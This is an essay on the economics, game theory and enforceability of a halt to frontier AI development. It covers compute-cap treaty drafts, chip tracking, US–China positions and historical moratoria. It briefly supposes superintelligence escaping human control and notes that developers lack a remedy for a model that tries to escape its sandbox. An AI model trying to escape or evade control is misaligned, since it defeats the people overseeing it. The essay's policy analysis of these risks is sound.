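If using AI for one more year makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. Jones starts with a ratio of about six. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, but they still have their whole lives to lose, so the ratio rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

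How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, people should use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent. An assumption about human preferences rather than AI thus changes the acceptable risk about eightfold. As Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model should accept far more risk if AI also lowers the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra purchases do.

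## Whether a halt could be enforced

Bostrom and Jones calculate when humanity should wait or stop, as if it could decide together. In practice, several governments would have to decide separately, and each would worry that another might carry on. In September 2026, President Trump gave this as his reason for refusing to slow AI down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

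### The race as a game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, describes two countries that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or stop. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both score 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its machine, it gains 10 points and dominates the other, which loses 10. If the winner loses control, both lose 90. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one country's average score if the risk of losing control is 5 percent or 20 percent.

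| The country's choice | 5% risk, rival stops | 5% risk, rival races | 20% risk, rival stops | 20% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |
| Stop | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |

At a 5 percent risk, racing scores higher whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and end up with −4.5, although both would have had 0 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a country does better to stop if it is sure its rival will stop, but to race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

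The two games differ only in the players' belief about the danger. With these numbers, one game becomes the other at a 10 percent risk of disaster, where the expected gain from winning safely (0.9 × 10) equals the expected loss from disaster (0.1 × 90). For someone who thought disaster 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI arms control quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks the risk would have to be "well north of 50%". That is right only if winning is about as good as disaster is bad. Few citizens would see it that way, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age, and so value winning more highly.

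A halt requires both the American and Chinese governments to believe that advanced AI is dangerous enough to stop developing. If Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Beijing puts it at 5 percent and finds that acceptable, Beijing will continue even when it is certain that Washington has stopped.

Verification alone would not prevent a race in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing. Only a penalty of more than 5 points would make stopping the better choice. In the stag hunt, verification may be enough. At a 20 percent risk, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. At a 12 percent risk, that threshold rises to about 81 percent. Inspectors are therefore most useful when governments consider the danger serious but not overwhelming.

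Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how distrust can override fear. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the superintelligence. If inspections cut the risk from China to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

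Real rivals are rarely equal, which makes agreement harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if the winner has raced. In its main example, the winner gets all the benefits. The paper's formulas imply that two equal rivals can sustain a joint pause once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will accept a joint pause even for a much milder disaster, but the laggard will refuse unless disaster is 3.1 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would probably lose if both were careful, so it has more to gain by racing. If the loser could expect half the winner's benefits, the laggard's threshold would fall to about 1.1. A leader that wants a pause may therefore have to offer its rival a share of the benefits.

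Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on safety tests, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by threatening to retaliate later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows why this threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends once one country builds it. The cautious option in the paper's model is to continue at a safer speed, so the model fits a slowdown better than a ban. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, and first place is worth $10 trillion more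 than second, accelerating gains that country $2 trillion on average. A mutual slowdown can hold if both countries expect acceleration to do more than $2 trillion of damage.

### What inspectors would check

Researchers have been drafting treaties for a halt since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a fuller draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to bring in every other country, and each could check the other's compliance independently.

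The draft sets two thresholds for the number of calculations in a training run. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² calculations (ten thousand billion billion). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would forbid anything larger. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many calculations. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new frontier models.

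Only a few companies can make the specialized chips that frontier training needs. Scher and colleagues would have governments track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Their proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but hardly any households. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

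Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that nobody can count AI the way they can count planes or missiles. The objection holds for models' capabilities, which even their developers measure poorly. Chips are physical and much easier to count, but a count shows only what a country could train.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project to build it would be separate from ordinary AI development, and governments could keep its chips away from those their armed forces use. That separation is doubtful today because the companies closest to superintelligence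 sell earlier versions of the same technology to the public.

Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could take other steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues do not specify those steps, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center in an airstrike. Sanctions and limits on chip exports might well stop a small country. Using force against China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the main deterrent would be the threat that the other side would resume its own work.

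That deterrent requires inspectors to catch a violation before the violator has won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this would be too hard, because a few months' lead could become permanent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a large stock of chips could move quickly once it decided to break the agreement. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors.

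A halt would have to cover everyone who could continue the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They would lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had solved problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and after governments had strong controls on misuse. They accept that their plan gives up valuable technology and the American lead, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider that potential abuse a smaller threat to freedom than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence.

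### Better methods need less compute

The main weakness of any compute threshold is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a little over four years after the agreement began, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one trained at the original upper limit. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

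Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. They propose that governments instead forbid research into more efficient general methods, as governments already restrict some work on nuclear and chemical weapons. Specialized systems, such as software for self-driving cars, would be exempt. Medium-sized runs permitted under the agreement could use only approved methods. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which makes such checks conceivable.

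This is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. Russell's whiteboard argument still applies, since a better algorithm may fit on a page. The estimate of how many people have the skills also matters less when software can do some of the work, as Claude already does at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. They judged their plan technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but by their reasoning it would have to be stricter now.

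### Where governments stand

The US government has chosen self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

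As reported, the accord does not limit what a company may train. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", Basu reports. If Congress later ordered a halt, the auditors could help enforce it because they would already know how to inspect the companies. But Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence, would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

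China rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. Amodei had asked for cooperation with Beijing but had also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The analyst Lian Jye Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

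This is roughly how Roussel and colleagues' laggard would respond to terms that preserve the leader's advantage. China may be more open to other terms. When President Xi visited the United States later that month, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned another round of talks for November. Afterwards the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", as ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports.

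An ambassador's appeal commits a government to nothing, and agreeing to report incidents is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could provoke it to start. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is some evidence against their view of China, but a company's plan is not necessarily the government's policy.

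American AI companies that agreed among themselves to pause would risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and struck down the ban. It could reject a safety argument from AI companies in the same way. A company may still pause by itself, and rivals may lobby together for a law. They also have more freedom to agree on safety standards than on how much to train. Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to a joint voluntary pause, because companies that obey a government order are not conspiring with one another.

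### Four precedents

Scientists and governments have tried to halt other dangerous work. The table compares four attempts.

| | What stopped | Who stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Biologists, voluntarily | About seven months, 1974–75 | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear tests | All test explosions | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nearly three years, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
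| Gain-of-function research | New US funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government | Just over three years, 2014–17 | Officials began reviewing risky projects one by one |
| Heritable genome editing | Nothing worldwide, though scientists asked everyone not to create babies with edited genes | Many countries, under their own laws | Calls since 2015, with no agreed end | A Chinese scientist ignored the calls in 2018, and most of the national bans remain |

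The recombinant DNA halt began when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to wait. As far as anyone knows, everyone did wait. As with AI, leading researchers raised the alarm and few laboratories could do the work. But most of those laboratories belonged to universities, and nobody risked losing a trillion-dollar business by waiting. The biologists also had a good idea of how to make the experiments safer, by using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. AI developers can build better sandboxes, but they have no comparable remedy for a model that tries to escape.

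The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a halt between rivals such as the United States and China. Three powers stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors, which shows that hostile powers can hold back a strategic weapon. But France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared during the halt, and within two months it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. A country could similarly prepare for the end of an AI halt by building up an overhang of unused capacity.

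Countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, but they have no comparable way to detect an AI training run. Even for nuclear tests, problems with verification limited the scope of a lasting agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. An AI treaty might similarly limit large data centers and leave out the research that is hardest for inspectors to detect.

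The US government could enforce the pause on gain-of-function research because it funded the work. The pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories, and officials exempted some projects. Virologists disagreed about whether the experiments helped prevent pandemics or risked starting one, much as Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to build stronger models in order to study them. The question was still unsettled after the three-year pause, and Trump ordered another in 2025. The government has less power over AI companies, which raise most of their money privately, but it can influence who gets advanced chips.

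The campaign against heritable genome editing shows how hard it is to prevent work that one person can do. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019, 18 scientists called for a global moratorium, perhaps lasting five years, but governments never agreed on one. Few people are known to have followed He's example, probably because most scientists condemned it and few parents wanted the procedure. Frontier AI still takes far more equipment than an embryo laboratory, but falling compute requirements are narrowing that difference. Demand for AI is also very high, and none of the four halts had to stop a large and profitable industry.

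### What would show whether a halt can hold

The United States and China could test verification before signing anything. Each could let the other's inspectors into one data center to judge whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one, then compare their answers with the operator's records. If the inspectors were nearly always right and learned no military or commercial secrets, a treaty would look much more practical. If they could succeed only by learning those secrets, Coe and Vaynman's explanation for failed arms control would apply to AI too.

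Governments could also compare the number of advanced chips that manufacturers have sold with the number that inspectors can find. A small gap would matter little, but if enough chips were missing for a frontier training run, nobody could rule out a secret project.

It would be harder to show that a country or company will stay stopped when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's short, self-imposed pauses do not show this. A pause that lasted for months under outside supervision, while a rival pulled ahead, would be much better evidence. The new channel between Washington and Beijing offers an earlier and easier test. If either government used it to report an embarrassing failure that the other could not have discovered, that would be a reason to trust its word on larger matters.

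A halt would be failing if a country broke the rules and the others did nothing, or if governments kept exempting their own companies. It could also fail while everyone obeyed the thresholds, if research kept reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Independent researchers could measure that amount each year, and if it kept falling by two thirds annually, the limits on research would not be working.
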